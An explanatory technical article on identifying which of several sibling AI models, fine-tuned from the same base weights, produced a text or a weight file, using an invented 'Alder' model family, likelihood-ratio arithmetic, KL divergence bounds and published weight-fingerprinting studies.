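# Telling apart sibling models fine-tuned from the same base weights

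## Sibling models and what it means to identify one

Sibling models are AI models made separately from the same starting weights. A company trains a large model once, at great expense, and other developers (or the same company, later) adapt copies of it for particular jobs. The adapted copies resemble one another because most of what they can do comes from the shared starting point. If one of them gives a harmful answer or turns up in a product that its licence forbids, it may be hard to tell which sibling it is, even if the family is easy to identify.

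### How one model becomes thousands

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts them using examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, from fine-tuning, further training on additional data to suit a model to a task or make it more useful in general. A base model is a pretrained model whose weights are the starting point for other models. If its developer publishes the weights for download, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it.

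The examples below use an invented family of models. A company releases a base model called Alder. A retailer fine-tunes Alder on customer enquiries to make Alder-Service. A software firm fine-tunes Alder on code to make Alder-Code. Six months later, the firm trains Alder-Code further on newer code and releases Alder-Code 2. A hobbyist then combines the weights of Alder-Service and Alder-Code into a single model, Alder-Merge.

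In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. If $\theta$ stands for the complete list of a model's weights, then

$$\theta_{\text{Code}} = \theta_{\text{Alder}} + \delta_{\text{Code}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{Code}}$ is the weight difference, also called a task vector. This is expensive. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 14 gigabytes, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's reckoning, and the running averages that a common training algorithm keeps for each weight add about 56 more.

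Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to avoid learning a full set of new weights. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$, of size $d_{out} \times d_{in}$, and learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. The model then uses $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor) in place of $W$. The thin matrices hold $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ numbers instead of $d_{in}d_{out}$, where $r$, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives an intuition for why so few can be enough: fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with pre-training datasets and usually cover a narrower field, so using a full set of new weights to store what they add is wasteful.

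The resulting small file is a LoRA adapter. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a user must load the adapter with its base unless the developer has merged the adapter into the base weights after training. An investigator may therefore find Alder-Service as an adapter of a few megabytes or as a complete model of many gigabytes.

Merging, in the sense of combining two or more models, needs no training at all. The simplest merge is an average:

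$$\theta_{\text{Merge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{\text{Service}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{\text{Code}} = \theta_{\text{Alder}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_{\text{Service}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_{\text{Code}}$$

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 14-gigabyte model to about 3.5 gigabytes. The rounding changes almost every weight a little but leaves behaviour mostly intact. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages developers to publish quantized versions in separate repositories for users with limited computing power, so one fine-tune can easily appear under several names.

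Distillation, a different kind of copying, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". If a rival trains an unrelated model on thousands of Alder-Code's answers, the result may write rather like Alder-Code yet contain none of Alder's weights. Researchers disagree about whether such a model belongs to the family. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, count distillation among the ways of producing a descendant. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call a model "derived from" another only if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters. The narrower definition is safer here, because similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that anybody copied a file. A student that starts from a copy of its teacher's weights is a descendant under either definition.

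A single base model can have thousands of derivatives because adapters take little compute to train and hosting is free. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, listed close to three million of them in mid-2026. By one count, the site had 38,823 derivatives of 17 base models from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. That is an average of nearly 2,300 per base model, and all but about a thousand of the derivatives were adapters.

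### Parents, siblings and cousins

Lineage is the record of which model came from which. A model's parent is the model whose weights its fine-tuning started from. Alder is the parent of Alder-Service and Alder-Code, so those two are siblings. Alder-Code 2 is a child of Alder-Code and a grandchild of Alder. If the retailer had also trained Alder-Service further, the resulting model and Alder-Code 2 would be cousins, since their parents are siblings.

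Version numbers are a poor guide to whether two models are siblings. If the software firm had gone back to Alder and fine-tuned it on a larger collection of code, it might well have still called the result Alder-Code 2, and that model would have been Alder-Code's sibling. Model cards, the documentation pages attached to models on Hugging Face, have a field for linking to a newer version. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the field points users to the latest release. It doesn't record which weights the training began from.

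Merges are harder to classify because they have more than one parent. Alder-Merge and Alder-Code 2 are half-siblings through their shared parent, Alder-Code, and also cousins through Alder-Service. A diagram that allows each model at most one parent cannot show this, which is why Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, left merges out when they compared relatives. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, also exclude them. Hugging Face has a category for merges, alongside fine-tunes, adapters and quantized versions, and lets the uploader list two or more parents.

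Real model families are lopsided. Laufer and colleagues describe one that began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and had grown to 147 models over five generations. Thirteen of the base model's eighteen children were quantized versions, and the other five were fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own.

### Four questions that sound alike

"Which model is this?" can mean at least four things, and a method that works for one may not help with another.

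An investigator can check whether a weight file is model A by comparing it with a known copy of model A. If every byte agrees, a checksum (a short number computed from the whole file) confirms the match in seconds. If someone has quantized the weights or saved them in another format, the checksums differ and the investigator has to compare the weight values.

*Was this model derived from A?* This question is about the model's history. All four of Alder's descendants were derived from Alder, so a "yes" doesn't tell them apart. Derivation also has a direction. Ogawa and colleagues point out that output similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two models came first.

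An investigator can check whether a chatbot service has changed by comparing its answers today with its answers last month, without learning which model is behind it. But a change in the service is weak evidence that the model's weights have changed, because the operator can also rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany each user's message) or connect the service to a new collection of documents. Shao and colleagues classify both as changes that leave the weights unaltered.

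*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang et al., 2025) treats identifying which model wrote a text as a classification task, in which the text is assigned to one of several sources, human or machine. The investigator may have only the text, with no model file or service to examine.

Suppose the retailer quietly replaces Alder-Service with a 4-bit copy to save money. Four things are then true at once: the new file fails the checksum, it is still derived from Alder-Service, the service has changed slightly, and someone who attributes the service's next answer to Alder-Service is right for most purposes.

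An incident investigator usually starts with a harmful output and needs to know which model produced it. The investigator soon also needs to know whether the service has changed since the incident, because if it has, experiments on it today may reveal little about the model that produced the output. The file comparison becomes relevant if the operator hands over weights.

A licensor mostly cares whether a model was derived from theirs. In *DNA*, a study of image generators, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that licence compliance and responsibility depend on finding the exact variant within a family. I think that is too strong for licences in general, because whether it holds depends on whose licence is at stake.

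Alder's maker only has to show that the defendant's model descends from Alder, whichever member of the family the defendant used. The firm behind Alder-Code has to show descent from Alder-Code in particular, which is harder because Alder-Service inherited most of the same features. Ogawa and colleagues add the case of a customer who pays a vendor for a fine-tuned model and receives only online access to it. The customer wants to know whether the vendor used the agreed base and whether later updates still descend from it.

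The question a court considers depends on the claim. In a licence dispute, it is whether one model was derived from another. In an injury claim, it is more likely to be which model produced the output, and then whether that model is the one the defendant released. Proof that a chatbot descends from Alder would not show that Alder-Service, rather than Alder-Merge, gave the advice that hurt someone.

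### What the investigator can see

Researchers distinguish three levels of access to a model. White-box access includes the weights, so an investigator can compare them directly with another model's and run the model at will. Grey-box access lets the investigator submit a text and receive the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). Black-box access provides only the text the model generates.

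Token probabilities are more useful than they may sound, because the investigator can choose the text. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the log probability of the whole is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The calculation involves no random sampling, so a second examiner can in principle reproduce the figure. The examiner computes it for the disputed text under both Alder-Code and Alder-Service. The difference between the two figures is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the text favours one model over the other.

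An investigator with output-only access can design prompts to bring out differences between siblings if the service is live, but not if all they have is a screenshot or a forum post. Access to the candidate models also matters. Wang and colleagues assume that the examiner has only an image from the suspect source but can download and run every candidate model. That is realistic for a family of open-weight models, but not if Alder-Service exists only on the retailer's servers.

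At any of these levels, the investigator looks for one of two kinds of trace. A natural fingerprint is a measurable trait of the weights or outputs that nobody put there on purpose, such as a habit of phrasing. A planted identifier is a mark that a developer deliberately trained or wrote into a model to recognise it later. Shao and colleagues call planted marks watermarks, and note that other researchers call some of them fingerprints. In practice, the two kinds differ in timing, because nobody can plant an identifier in copies that are already in circulation.

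### Listed and unlisted candidates

Closed-set identification means choosing among listed candidates, while open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these". Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues observe in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) that most earlier work on attributing text was closed-set.

A closed-set method returns a name from its list even when the model that wrote the text is not on it. If Alder-Code 2 wrote the disputed text and the list contains only Alder-Service, Alder-Code and Alder-Merge, the method will probably name Alder-Code, perhaps with a high score. This mistake is especially likely among siblings, because the missing model may closely resemble one on the list.

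Some methods are open-set about families and closed-set within them. Wang and colleagues' method can reject an image from outside every listed family, but once it accepts a family, it assumes that the list of members is complete. They say that rejecting an unlisted member is harder and mostly outside their scope, and argue that an auditor of open-weight models can enumerate the public versions. That works for a licensing audit of published models, but less well for an incident, where the model responsible may be an adapter that someone trained at home and never uploaded.

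### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a method names the right model, and it means little without the chance level. Guessing is right 12.5% of the time with eight equally common candidates and half the time with two, so an accuracy of 60% is impressive in an eight-way test but poor in a two-way one. If one candidate wrote most of the test texts, always naming that candidate beats these figures without any skill. How similar the candidates are matters as much as how many there are, and eight models from eight companies are far easier to tell apart than eight adapters on Alder. The amount of evidence per decision matters as much too. Chen and colleagues judge sets of images together, and a score for a set doesn't carry over to a single image.

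Many tests return a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as a match. AUROC summarises such a test without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random true match scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but an investigator has to choose a threshold, and two tests with the same AUROC can perform very differently when that threshold is strict.

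The figures that matter at that point are the detection rate (the share of true matches that the test catches) and the false positive rate (the share of wrong candidates that it flags as matches). A small false positive rate can still produce many false matches. If the rate is 1%, a test run on 2,000 siblings, one of which is the source, will flag about 20 wrong models and at most one correct one. Comparing models in pairs can produce many more false matches. Laufer and colleagues note that 500 children of one parent form 124,750 sibling pairs. At the same 1% rate, comparing them all could produce more than 1,200 false matches.

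A false positive rate also depends on which wrong candidates the researchers tried. Shao and colleagues require a low rate to avoid wrongful accusations, but their wrong candidates are independently developed models. A test for descent from Alder could have a rate of almost zero against such models and still correctly flag Alder-Service, Alder-Code and Alder-Merge every time. That test would not help anyone decide which of the three wrote a harmful answer.

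## How much evidence two nearly identical models can give

To decide whether Alder-Service or Alder-Code wrote a harmful answer, an examiner can use only the tokens to which the two models assign different probabilities. If the differences are small, each token provides little evidence, so the examiner needs a lot of text. The examiner can estimate roughly how much using basic probability theory.

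### The likelihood ratio and its average

For a prompt $x$ and a disputed text $y$, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{p_{\text{Code}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{Service}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_i \log\frac{p_{\text{Code}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}{p_{\text{Service}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. If Alder-Code gives the next token a probability of 0.30 and Alder-Service gives it 0.24, that token adds 0.22 nats in favour of Alder-Code, and the token after it may subtract as much. A total of 0.7 nats means the text is about twice as probable under Alder-Code as under Alder-Service, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$.

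By Bayes' rule, a ratio of 2 doubles the examiner's starting odds that Alder-Code wrote the text, so the final probability depends on those starting odds. Even odds become 2 to 1 in favor, and odds of 10 to 1 against become 5 to 1 against.

If Alder-Code did write the text, the next token adds, on average,

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{Code}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{Code}}(v)}{p_{\text{Service}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token the model could have produced at that point. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if both models give every token the same probability. A text therefore favours its true source on average, though not every time.

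The chain rule in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) splits the divergence between two sequences into the divergence of the first item plus the expected divergence of the rest, given the first. Applying it token by token shows that the total divergence over a text of $N$ tokens is $N$ times the average per-token divergence, even though each token depends on the ones before it.

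If one model gives two words equal probability at some point in a text and its sibling gives them 52.2% and 47.8%, the divergence there is about 0.001 nats. For small differences, divergence grows with the square of the gap in probability, so halving the gap from 2.2 to 1.1 percentage points cuts the evidence to a quarter and quadruples the text the examiner needs.

### What 0.001 nats per token allows

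If each token gives an average of 0.001 nats of evidence, a 400-token answer gives 0.4 nats, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. An examiner who started at even odds would end at about 3 to 2.

Individual answers also scatter widely around that average. For nearly identical models the variance of $\Lambda$ is about twice its mean, so the standard deviation here is about 0.9 nats, more than double the expected 0.4. When both models are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule is to name the one that makes the text more probable. By a normal approximation, this rule would be right about 67% of the time.

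*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a limit on how well any procedure, human or machine, can tell two sources of text apart. For a procedure that reads the whole text, the advantage (how much more often it answers "A" to A's texts than to B's) is at most the square root of half the total divergence. If the total divergence is 0.4 nats, accuracy can be at most 72%.

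Sibling models are easier to tell apart with more text. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a person's. It uses a sequential test, in which the judge keeps reading until the odds reach a chosen level, such as 99 to 1. The expected length is roughly the evidence required divided by the average evidence per token. An appendix to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies the method to two language models, dividing by the difference in how well they predict the text. If one of them wrote the text, that difference is the KL divergence. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats, so telling apart two siblings that differ by 0.001 nats per token takes about 4,600 tokens on average.

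With 1,000 equally likely siblings, the true one starts at odds of 1 to 999. To raise those odds to 99 to 1, the examiner needs a likelihood ratio of about $99 \times 999 \approx 98{,}900$ over each rival, or 11.5 nats. At 0.001 nats per token, that takes about 11,500 tokens on average, or nearly thirty answers of 400 tokens.

| Equally likely siblings | Nats needed over each rival | Tokens for the average evidence to reach that | Tokens for a fixed-length comparison to be wrong at most 1% of the time |
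|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 4,600 | 10,800 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 6,800 | 18,700 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 9,200 | 27,600 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 11,500 | 36,400 |

The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 siblings to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats. But 11,500 tokens is a lower limit. Among 999 wrong models, a few will fit the text unusually well by chance, and the examiner has to rule those out too. The last column allows for this by adding up every wrong model's chance of a lucky fit, again under a normal approximation. It is the safer guide for someone who can't collect more answers.

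### Where the assumptions fail

All these figures assume every rival is equally distant from the true model. Real families have close pairs, and the nearest rival largely determines how much text the examiner needs. For small changes, Alder-Merge would lie about halfway between its two parents, so its divergence from Alder-Code would be about a quarter of Alder-Service's. Ruling out Alder-Merge would then take about four times as much text as ruling out Alder-Service.

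They also assume that one listed model wrote the whole text. If the list omits the true source, the likelihood ratio usually still grows as the text gets longer, so more text makes the wrong answer look more certain. A person's edits cause a milder version of the problem, since no candidate model generated those words.

The examiner also needs the exact probabilities that applied when the model wrote the text. These probabilities depend on the full prompt, including any system prompt, and on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. A screenshot usually doesn't show the full prompt or the sampling settings.

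Even with all of that, the software matters. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a training run in which one program generated text from a model and another computed its probabilities. Although both programs used the same weights, small differences in arithmetic produced a KL divergence of around 0.001 between them, as large as the divergence between siblings in the worked example. Software that always performs the arithmetic in the same order brought the divergence to zero, but an examiner can use this fix only with control over how the candidates run.

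### How far apart real fine-tunes are

Most fine-tunes probably differ by much more than 0.001 nats per token. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated divergences from models' log probabilities for 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection. The median was 0.40 bits per byte across 66 pairs of a fine-tune and its base, 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type, and 2.2 for random pairs of any type.

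At roughly four bytes per English token, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token, a thousand times the figure in the example. A dozen tokens would be enough to pick one sibling out of 1,000 at that rate. This result is doubtful because the candidate models did not write the passages, the estimate is an approximation, and a median can hide some very light fine-tunes. The pairs were also parents and children, not siblings. In this method, divergence behaves like a squared distance, so two children that moved away from their base in unrelated directions would diverge from each other about twice as much as from the base. Children trained on nearly the same data could diverge much less.

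Two snapshots of one model taken 1,000 training steps apart, late in pretraining, may be a better guide to close relatives. Kishino and colleagues put the difference between them at about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. The lower figure is about 0.03 nats per token, so gathering 11.5 nats of evidence takes around 400 tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token is therefore a hard case, such as a small patch to an existing fine-tune.

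In the same measurements, quantizing a model to 8 bits changed its log probabilities by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, slightly more than the typical fine-tune did. If the retailer served a quantized copy of Alder-Service and the examiner tests full-precision versions of both candidates, the mismatch could be larger than the difference between the candidates. It might partly cancel, because quantization shifted related models in nearly the same direction. Among eight Llama 2 models, the average similarity between the shifts was 0.98, where 1 means identical directions.

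### Counting answers instead of tokens

Many classifiers return only a name, with no likelihood. The examiner can still combine several answers by majority vote. For a two-way choice and a classifier that is right with probability $a$ on each independent answer, a 99% reliable vote needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2.33^2\,a(1-a)}{(a-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

answers, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 1% in one tail of a normal curve. A classifier that is right 55% of the time needs about 540 answers. At 60% it needs about 130, and at 70% about 30.

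Voting wastes some of the evidence, because a reply that barely favours one sibling counts as much as one that strongly favours it. If the siblings differ by 0.001 nats per token, a perfect examiner would identify the right one 55% of the time from a reply of about 32 tokens. Voting over 540 such replies takes about 17,000 tokens, whereas adding up log-likelihood ratios across replies would give the same reliability with about 10,800.

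Independence is the harder condition to meet. In an extreme case, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, so that it would always choose the most probable token. The model produced only 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. A classifier that misclassified this shared opening would have made the same error on all 1,000 responses.

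Ordinary random sampling gives more variety, but answers to one prompt still share its topic and any quirks the siblings have on that topic. Suppose the examiner collects 540 answers by asking 54 questions ten times each, and the classifier's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.2. By the usual formula for clustered samples, those answers provide only as much evidence as about 190 independent ones. For the classifier that is right 55% of the time, the vote's reliability drops from 99% to about 92%. Spreading the 540 answers over more questions would make the vote more reliable.

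### Choosing prompts, and when no prompt can help

An average difference of 0.001 nats per token could come from a tiny difference on every prompt or a large one on a few. Suppose Alder-Service and Alder-Code respond identically to 99 prompts in 100 and differ by 0.1 nats per token on the other one. An examiner who uses only prompts on which the models differ needs 115 tokens to collect 11.5 nats of evidence, instead of 11,500.

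Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, tested this idea on 100 LoRA adapters of one small Qwen model. Half had trained on data that included questions about politics and government, and the task was to tell which half an adapter belonged to. Questions about politics separated the groups much better than questions on topics none of the adapters had trained on, though even those did better than chance. The researchers also found useful questions without knowing what distinguished the groups, by looking for the ones on which the adapters' answers varied most. The method in *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) instead compares how prompts and outputs vary together in two models to find the kinds of prompt that account for the difference.

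Helm and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how often a random set of questions fails. Suppose the groups differ along $r$ separate lines and a random question misses any given line with probability $\rho$. If there are enough labelled models to learn from, the chance that $m$ questions leave the examiner no better off than guessing is at most about $r\rho^m$. With $r=5$ and $\rho=0.7$, the values in one of their simulations, the bound is 14% for ten questions and 0.4% for twenty. When they had too few labelled models, asking more questions stopped helping.

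Choosing prompts helps only if some prompt brings out a difference. If two siblings behave differently only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, their responses to prompts without it give no evidence about which one wrote them.

Some models differ in their weights but never in their outputs. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weight file and its checksum but leaves the calculation the same. Kishino and colleagues point out that many sets of weights give the same output probabilities for this reason. The divergence between such models is zero on every prompt and the likelihood ratio is always 1, so telling them apart requires the weights or other records.

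### A test that needs no training

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) turns the likelihood comparison into a formal test. The user sorts the candidate models into two lists, such as those an employer forbids and those it approves. The null hypothesis is that an approved model wrote the text. The test computes the average negative log probability per token under each candidate and rejects the null hypothesis if any forbidden model scores lower than all the approved ones. With one model on each list, the result depends only on the sign of $\Lambda$.

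The researchers prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, as long as the candidates' average divergence along the text stays above some minimum $\epsilon$. Their proof allows each token to depend on everything before it. For a version that treats token probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001, the false positive rate is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\epsilon^2}{95.4}\right)$$

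where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of forbidden models and $N$ is the number of tokens. The bound on missed detections has the same form, with the number of approved models in front. With one model on each list and a separation of 1 nat per token, 440 tokens guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. With 999 forbidden models, it takes about 1,100.

For close siblings the guarantee is far too cautious. Because $\epsilon$ is squared in the bound, a separation of 0.001 nats would require about 440 million tokens, compared with 10,800 in the table above. The proof allows each token's evidence to vary widely, but the more similar two models are, the less it varies. Radvand and colleagues also prove a minimum number of tokens that any test needs, for the simplified case of independent tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, no test can keep both error rates at 1% with fewer than about 3,200 tokens.

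A second version of the test covers an open set, where the text could come from model A or any other source. It attributes the text to A if the text is about as predictable under A as A's own writing typically is. But a sibling's text may be just as predictable under A, even if the two models tend to use different words. The published experiments with this version used human writing as the alternative, so they don't show whether it would reject a sibling's text.

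If a service returns only text, an examiner can estimate each next-token probability by sampling repeatedly from the same point. On Wikipedia passages, with the false positive rate held to 1%, the detection rate for Llama 3's texts was 87% with exact probabilities and 50% with estimates from 1,000 samples per token.

For the attribution test, the researchers gave the first 30 tokens of news and Wikipedia passages to Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B), Falcon (7B) and Qwen (32B), and had each model produce 300-token texts. Each model in turn was the suspect, with the other three as alternatives. False positive rates never exceeded 2%. The test missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts, but none of Llama 2's. The highest miss rate for Falcon or Qwen was 4%.

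Radvand and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the similarity between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but their figures support that only in part. On the news texts, Llama 3 was the only model with any misses, yet Falcon had the same 2% false positive rate as Llama 2. If every comparison used the same texts, about as many of Llama 3's missed texts were wrongly attributed to Falcon as to Llama 2. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives clearer evidence of a family effect. Its test, which compares two batches of answers, detected every swap between models except some within the Llama family, for which its detection rate fell to about 75%.

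Meta trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 separately from scratch, so they share no parent weights and are not siblings. Two adapters trained on the same base would usually be more alike, so the test's 300-token results don't show how well it would tell them apart.

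## Experiments that compare the weights

An investigator who has the weight files can compare two models number by number, no matter how little text the models have produced. But the choice of method matters, because most published weight comparisons test whether a model belongs to a family and give every sibling in that family nearly the same score.

### Identical files

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If the retailer's file has the same hash as the published Alder-Service file, the two files are identical, and the investigator can identify the sibling without statistics.

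A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash. If someone has only re-saved the model in another format or split it into more files, the investigator can load both models and hash each weight matrix separately. This method fails after quantization or a harmless rearrangement, such as the hidden-unit swap described in the last section.

Two LoRA adapters can also have different weights but the same effect on the model. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $X$, the pairs $(B, A)$ and $(BX, X^{-1}A)$ can have different hashes but have the same product $BA$, so the investigator should compare the products rather than the separate matrices.

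### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

Most weight fingerprints are meant to catch developers who fine-tune someone else's model and present it as their own, so their designers looked for features that further training barely changes.

One such feature is the direction of the vector formed by listing all of a model's weights. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *HuRef* (2024) reports that once pretraining has converged, this direction hardly changes during continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rearranging the weights would lower the cosine, so HuRef also compares combinations of weight matrices that stay the same when the units are reordered.

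A cruder fingerprint uses only a few numbers per layer. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) takes the standard deviation of each of the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. These numbers form a curve from the first layer to the last, and the paper measures how closely two models' curves correlate. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention weights themselves, after matching the layers of one model to those of the other.

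Two other methods need the weights but also run the model. REEF feeds the same inputs to both models and compares their internal activations. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the effects of a network's random initial weights. These give an untrained model slight preferences among output tokens, even on meaningless input, and training weakens the preferences without erasing them. The test feeds random inputs to two models, finds the output positions that both score lowest, and checks whether the two models' scores at each position are correlated across inputs. In a small model, the surviving correlation was only about 0.006, but it stayed above chance throughout training. Models that started from different random seeds did not match, even when trained on the same data in the same order.

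All these methods can recognise models from the same family. On a benchmark of 58 models, Tong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.995 for the attention curves, 0.994 for the rearrangement-proof version of HuRef, 0.992 for SeedPrints and 0.914 for REEF. AWM separated all 60 related pairs from all 90 unrelated pairs on its designers' benchmark. On the same pairs, REEF had an AUROC of 0.778 and identified only 30% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

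Comparing attention curves can produce false matches. Yoon and colleagues found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs of models. But when Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran the method on 27 pairs of independently trained models, six scored above 0.9. Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model of similar size scored 0.956, higher than the 0.927 that Yoon and colleagues reported for Huawei's disputed Pangu model and Qwen2.5-14B.

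Heavy retraining causes the opposite error. Tong and colleagues took a small model pretrained on web text and trained it further on computer code. The attention curves, REEF and both versions of HuRef failed to detect the relationship, but SeedPrints detected it. In the published version of their paper, they caution that most earlier evaluations tested lineage only after fine-tuning, where detection is considerably easier.

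### Why siblings get the same score

A fingerprint that survives more changes to a model reveals less about those changes. SeedPrints is the extreme case because every descendant of Alder inherits the same random starting numbers. A perfect version of the test would therefore give Alder-Service, Alder-Code and Alder-Merge the same result.

Tong and colleagues compared Llama 2 with five models that different developers had trained from it for finance, conversation, mathematics, medicine and code, using between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. All five scored above 0.99 with REEF. With the attention curves, four scored 0.999 or higher and the code model scored 0.948. Meta could use these results to show that all five models descend from Llama 2, but the results would not help anyone tell whether a seized file was the finance model or the medical one.

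Chen, Shang and Liu measured the trade-off more directly, on 20 parent-child pairs. Every pair scored between 0.996 and 1.000 on AWM, HuRef and the attention curves. On the researchers' own measure, subspace alignment, the same pairs scored between 0.184 and 0.992. Subspace alignment finds the 256 strongest directions in each weight matrix and measures how far the least-aligned of them have rotated. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 5,200 examples from a public instruction dataset, its alignment with the base was 0.976, and with all 52,000 it was 0.889.

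This shows that the fine-tuning is visible in the weights, but a score against the base measures only how far a model's weights have moved. Two siblings can move equally far in different directions. Three versions of Tulu 3 scored 0.787, 0.783 and 0.783 against their common ancestor, so an investigator could not use those scores to work out which version a file contained. To identify a sibling, the investigator has to compare directions as well as distances.

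### Subtracting the base

Suppose Alder's weights form a vector of length 100, and fine-tuning adds a weight difference of length 1 to make each child. Suppose also that $\delta_{\text{Service}}$ and $\delta_{\text{Code}}$ are perpendicular to each other and to Alder. The cosine between the two children is then

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999$$

Nearly all of that similarity comes from Alder. Once the investigator subtracts Alder's weights from both models, the cosine between the two differences is 0. If a third file's difference from Alder has a cosine near 1 with $\delta_{\text{Code}}$ and near 0 with $\delta_{\text{Service}}$, the file almost certainly came from Alder-Code.

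Fine-tuning moves the weights of real sibling models in nearly orthogonal directions. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base and its descendants. The average cosine between two children's weight differences from their true parent was 0.023. Models have so many weights that two training runs on different data rarely move them in the same direction.

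The cosine rises if the investigator subtracts a child's weights instead of the base model's. The differences from Alder-Service to Alder and from Alder-Service to Alder-Code both reverse the customer-service training. If the two children's differences from Alder are perpendicular and equal in length, the three models form a triangle with a right angle at Alder, and the cosine measured from either child is about 0.71. Li and colleagues measured an average of 0.553 from a child.

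Li and colleagues use this asymmetry to find out which of two models is the parent. They bring in a third member of the family, measure the cosine from each of the two models, and label the one with the lower value as the parent. This was right in 95.3% of decisions. The same two values can help tell siblings from parent–child pairs, because two siblings should give two high values, while a parent and child should give one high and one low. This proved harder, with an AUROC of 0.898 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each kind of pair) of 82.4%. The family labels came from Hugging Face's metadata, so some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

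The direction test failed in 73 of 1,542 comparisons, usually because the child had moved much less than the third model or because both had moved in similar directions. Nearly half the failures came from one family of very small models, SmolLM2-135M.

Siblings can also have similar weight differences if they share training data, and subtracting too distant an ancestor exaggerates the similarity between close relatives. For example, subtracting Alder from Alder-Code and from Alder-Code 2 gives two differences that both contain $\delta_{\text{Code}}$. Subtracting Alder-Code from Alder-Code 2 instead leaves only the changes from the newer training.

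These experiments require the weights of the base and of every candidate, with the same shapes and in the same order. This requirement is easy to meet for published models. If someone has shuffled the hidden units, the investigator has to undo the shuffle first or use a measure that doesn't depend on their order.

### Spanner, step by step

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) computes a distance between two models from their weights alone, even if the models have different sizes or tokenizers.

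The method first multiplies the scaling factors between a model's layers into the neighbouring weight matrices, because doubling a factor and halving the matrix next to it leaves the output unchanged. It then finds the tokens that all the models share, 24,554 of them in most of Ritch's experiments. These tokens provide a common reference because every model has a list of numbers for a token such as "cat", even though the models may use unrelated internal coordinates.

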